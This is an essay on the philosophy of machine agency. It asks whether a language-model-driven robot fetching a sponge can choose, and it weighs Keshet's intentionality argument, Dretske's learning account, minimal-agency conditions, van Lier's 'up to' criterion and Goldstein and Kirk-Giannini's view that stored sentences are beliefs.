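Keshet uses a thermometer to explain what he thinks language models lack. A display of 22°C seems to be about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the display is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. The display has derived intentionality, which is meaning that a state has only because someone interprets it or assigns it a meaning. By contrast, when someone looks outside and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to her, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet says her thought has intrinsic intentionality.

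His objection to machine choice then needs two premises: that choosing for a reason requires states that mean something to the chooser, and that a language model's states have meaning only for the people who build and use it. If both are true, a language model cannot choose for a reason, however good its comparisons are.

According to Barandiaran and Almendros, a language model gets its meaning from its training text, which gets its meaning from what the writers meant. The model then writes reasoning that shapes its later output, so the meaning is borrowed again. When the sponge robot writes that sponges are usually near the sink and drives to the kitchen, it is using the meaning of sentences that people wrote about sinks.

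But a borrowed meaning can become one's own. A child doesn't invent the word "kitchen" either, and she may believe that sponges are near the sink only because someone told her. Keshet allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. If it does, some physical difference between the child and the thermometer should explain why only the child can be mistaken, and we need to know what that difference is before we can say which of them the robot resembles.

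### What learning could add

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed an answer in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He wanted to know how the meaning of a state could affect what a body does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the word she is singing has a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever the word meant. Meaning in the brain might be just as irrelevant to the body's movements.

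Dretske thought learning could make it relevant. Suppose a young bird eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and becomes ill. Afterwards it avoids butterflies with that pattern of orange and black. On his account, this happens in the following way:

1. A state in the bird's brain reliably occurs when there is a monarch in front of it. The state indicates monarchs.
2. Avoiding monarchs is good for the bird.
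3. Because the state indicates monarchs, learning gives it control over a movement, turning away.
4. The state now has the job of indicating monarchs, so it can occur in error. If the bird avoids a harmless butterfly that looks the same, it has made a mistake.

What the state indicates therefore explains why it causes the movement. A thermostat doesn't meet this standard. An engineer wired its temperature sensor to control the heater, so the engineer's knowledge of what the sensor indicates explains the connection. Dretske also excluded reflexes that evolution has built into an animal, since what happened to the animal's ancestors explains them.

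A trained robot falls somewhere between the bird and the thermostat. Engineers pick the training method and the examples, but no engineer decides which of the network's activations will steer the arm. The choice of examples made a large difference in an experiment by Chen and colleagues, where a physical arm trained with the objects in one layout mostly failed when the objects were moved, while one trained on four layouts mostly succeeded.

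On Dretske's account, the two arms may differ in what their states mean as well as in skill. When the object never moved during training, a memory of its usual place worked as well as a state that indicated where it actually was. When the layouts varied, a state that indicated the actual place worked better, and training could give it control of the arm because of what it indicated. To confirm this, researchers would have to find such a state and show that it steers the gripper.

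It is less clear what the account implies for a model trained on text. In such a model, a state gains influence because it helps predict the next word, so it may indicate only what people tend to write about sponges. Training that rewarded the robot for bringing sponges would be different, because states that indicated where sponges are would help it earn the reward. Engineers would have chosen that reward, but a dog learns for itself what the whistle means even though its trainer chooses the reward.

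Copying is a harder problem for Dretske. A company could load one trained network onto a thousand sponge robots, none of which has learned anything itself. If a state gets its meaning from the individual's own learning, the states of all thousand robots would lack meaning, although the robots would reach for sponges exactly as the original does. A defender could count the copying as part of each robot's history, since the company copied the network because it worked. This seems sensible, but it weakens Dretske's reason for excluding inherited reflexes, which also spread because they worked.

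Even a successful account of meaning would not show that the robot chooses. The bird turns away from a butterfly because of what a state in its brain indicates, but it may not have compared eating the butterfly with leaving it alone. To meet McCarthy's standard for choice, the robot would also have to use the states that represent the kitchen and the bathroom in a comparison.

### Owning an action

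Keshet's main argument is about commitment:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take one's actions as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense relevant to responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take their actions as their own.
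5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Promises illustrate Keshet's point. Someone who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed to do, can tell later whether she did it, and can stand by the promise or disown it. If she hurts someone during an epileptic seizure, the movement doesn't express any commitment of hers, and we normally don't blame her. Keshet says a language model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

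If Keshet is right about all of this, we shouldn't blame the sponge robot for the broken vase, but it may still have chosen the kitchen. A cat can choose between two cushions without regarding the choice as something it must answer for. Keshet also says that language models can't act freely, but he defines free will through the kind of agency that responsibility requires. To rule out choice as well, he would have to assume that every choice involves taking the action as one's own, which would mean that cats, and probably small children, can't make choices.

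A more modest form of commitment does matter for choosing, namely the stability that Bratman expects of intentions. If the sponge robot reconsidered its destination after every metre, we might hesitate to say that it had decided on the kitchen. But this stability consists of behaviour and internal organisation, which experimenters can measure, and the robot could have it without regarding the plan as its own.

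An engineer may be able to test a practical version of ownership. Suppose the robot finds a mug on the floor. If its records show that it knocked the mug off the table, it should report the damage and leave more room when it next passes the table. If the cat did it, the robot has no reason to change how it drives. A robot that reliably made this distinction would treat some events as results of its own actions.

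Keshet would say that this isn't enough. Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles, and he replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it or that it owns what it produces. But causal roles also include what happens between input and output, which can differ between systems that give the same answers. That leaves his claim that no causal role amounts to meaning or ownership, and a functionalist would ask him to argue for it.

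### What a bacterium has

Barandiaran and Almendros object that a language model has nothing at stake. They apply the account of minimal agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009, which sets three conditions for an agent:

- **Individuality:** it produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Norms of its own:** what is good or bad for it follows from what it needs to go on existing.
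- **Asymmetry in interaction:** it is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, which it regulates according to those norms.

A hospital patient illustrates the last condition. When a nurse cares for him, the result is good for him by his own norms, but the nurse, not the patient, is acting.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. They conclude that a language model fails the first two and partly fails the third. They think it is too early to judge robots that use such models, so the last column of this table applies their conditions to the sponge robot.

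| Condition | Bacterium | Language model | Sponge robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Builds its own parts and membrane | People maintain it, and it is unclear whether the system is the network, the text or the hardware | Has a distinct body, but people build and repair it |
| Norms of its own | Sugar is good for it because it needs sugar to survive | Its training target comes from outside | Needs electricity to move, but people set its goals |
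| Asymmetry in interaction | Swims up or down the sugar gradient | Starts when it receives a prompt, though its own text then shapes what it writes next | Usually starts with a request, then acts on its own text and sensor readings |

Barandiaran and Almendros support their verdict on norms by saying that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to look. This is too strong for models that run robots. In the office tests by Sharrock and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 recognised without being asked that it had turned the robot too far. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the new camera image served as a prompt. They could also say that the failed delivery was bad for the person who wanted butter, not for the robot.

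The sponge robot's battery seems to give it a need of its own, but with a flat battery the robot can stand in a cupboard for a year and start again when someone charges it, whereas a bacterium without energy falls apart. Suppose engineers built a robot that did have something to lose, because its memory gradually decayed unless it kept itself charged. If it compared the kitchen and the bathroom in exactly the same way as the sponge robot does, it is hard to see why only the new robot's comparison should count as choosing.

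The best reply to this objection is therefore that it concerns whether outcomes matter to the robot. A system can select an action for the sake of an outcome that doesn't affect its survival. People do this all the time. A woman who picks one of two birthday cards for a colleague is making a choice, although neither card will help her stay alive. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer this because they don't tie every norm to biology. They say that a person's habits also sustain one another, and that her goals serve to preserve the identity these habits make up. Picking the card might help the woman remain a considerate colleague.

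This makes their account more plausible for people, but it also means the account could apply to machines that are not alive. A robot whose habits sustained one another might develop norms of its own without a metabolism. An ordinary frozen network cannot do this, because using it doesn't change it.

### Letting things be up to the robot

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier describes an agent as something that things can be up to. She takes the idea from the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that agents settle what happens. An animal has to eat, but it can settle when and how fast it eats, and which way it takes to its food. At a minimum, an agent must settle how it does things, even if not what it does.

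The sponge robot seems to meet this minimum, because it is asked to look for a sponge and itself determines where to look. But van Lier leaves open whether this kind of independence is enough. A self-driving laboratory also designs and runs experiments without help, yet one could describe it as either autonomous or just more highly automated, since its training and equipment determine so much of how it works.

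She also asks whether a language model can choose not to respond. In the experiments by Mendi and Bent, Qwen3-8B could stay silent in a conversation, and the office robots had a command for waiting. In both cases the model still had to produce some output, even if only to indicate that it would do nothing. This doesn't seem to be a serious limit, since a person who decides to keep quiet can't stop their brain from working on the decision either.

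Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require that an agent's own history shape what it does. This excludes single-celled organisms such as bacteria, because their reactions seem to depend entirely on what kind of organism they are. But Barandiaran and Almendros treat a bacterium as a model agent, so we cannot simply combine the two accounts into one test for life or agency.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also exclude the chemistry system Coscientist, because it had a fixed set of four tools and started each task with no memory of the last. Both limits seem removable. If the sponge robot remembered finding a sponge in the bathtub last week, it might try the bathroom first, while an identical robot in another flat still started with the kitchen, and the difference would come from their own histories.

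### Goals that come from elsewhere

People also object that the robot wants a sponge only because someone told it to. On this view, a real choice must serve the chooser's own goals, and the robot makes no real choices because all its goals come from other people.

But people's goals don't come entirely from within either. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that every autonomous system starts with goals set by a designer, metaphorically counting "mother nature" as one. They think agents are distinguished by developing further goals of their own. For example, a capuchin monkey learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone to get food, and may then try to crack open whatever it finds.

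The outside source of a goal matters less than whether the goal can now be weighed against other considerations. This holds even though the person who requests a sponge is using the robot for a purpose, whereas evolution planned nothing. Someone whose parents raised her to be a violinist can still choose to practise, although we might doubt this if their influence had left her unable to consider anything else.

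The sponge robot does set itself new goals in a limited sense. When it finds the bathroom door closed, it forms the goal of getting someone to open the door. But this goal is only a means of getting the sponge, and it disappears when the errand ends, whereas the monkey's interest in cracking things open can outlast its search for food. A closer parallel to the monkey would be a robot that had found the door closed several times and began asking people every morning to leave it open, although nobody had told it to. That goal would come from the robot's own history, even if it began as a way of fetching things for others.

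Assigned goals therefore don't rule out choice, although they limit what the robot can choose. In the errand as described, it can choose the room but not whether sponges are worth looking for.

### Stored sentences as beliefs

Many of these objections assume that the robot has no beliefs or desires in the full sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some systems built around language models do have them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each resident has a file of English sentences that describe its goals and what it has observed. A language model uses the most relevant sentences to plan what the resident will do. One resident started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. She invited others and asked what they would like to do there, and the plans gradually developed.

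On many theories, a belief or desire is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour. A sentence such as "the party is on Tuesday" affects what a resident does, in combination with its goals, in much the way that a belief would. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the stored sentences are beliefs and desires. They go through the main theories one by one:

| What a belief or desire requires | Result for systems like Smallville's residents |
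|---|---|
| Tendencies to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | They have both |
| Behaviour that makes sense as rational in light of the belief or desire (Davidson, Dennett) | They have both |
| An internal representation with the right causal powers (Fodor) | They have both |
| Tendencies to act, think and have conscious experiences in certain ways (Schwitzgebel) | They are borderline believers if they aren't conscious |
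| For desire, a tendency to feel pleasure when the outcome seems to occur | They have no desires if they aren't conscious |
| The same causal role that the state has in human psychology | They may have neither |

Fodor held that people think in an inner language. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that these systems satisfy his hypothesis because the systems' inner language is English.

The thermometer problem arises again here. The sentences in the file have meaning because English speakers gave them one, as does a note on the refrigerator that says the milk is gone. The note can cause someone to buy milk, but only if a person reads and understands it. The stored sentences affect what the system does without any person reading them, and Searle would say that nobody understands them.

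A robot allows a partial answer that a chatbot doesn't. Suppose a technician mixes up the labels on the sponge robot's map, so that the command "move to the kitchen" sends it to the bathroom. When its camera shows a bathtub, the robot writes that this is not the kitchen and that the map must be wrong. From then on, it uses the bathroom's label to get to the kitchen. The word "kitchen" came from people, but the robot now applies it to rooms with a stove and corrects its map without needing anyone to interpret the word. This seems the best reason to think that cameras and wheels contribute to meaning. It won't persuade Searle, since the man inside would still see only symbols.

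Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider whether their argument wrongly implies that fictional characters have beliefs. A novelist might give each of her characters a full set of beliefs and desires and work out, step by step, what they would do. If playing the right role is enough for having beliefs, the characters seem to have them too. They are tempted to reply that only real things can have beliefs, and they mention causal power as one possible mark of being real.

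A physical robot should pass that test more easily than a character in a novel, because its stored sentences can make its wheels turn. Researchers can check whether a given sentence does this by editing it, just as they would to test a written plan. If changing the sentence never changes where the robot goes, the sentence is not working as a belief, even though it is in the file.
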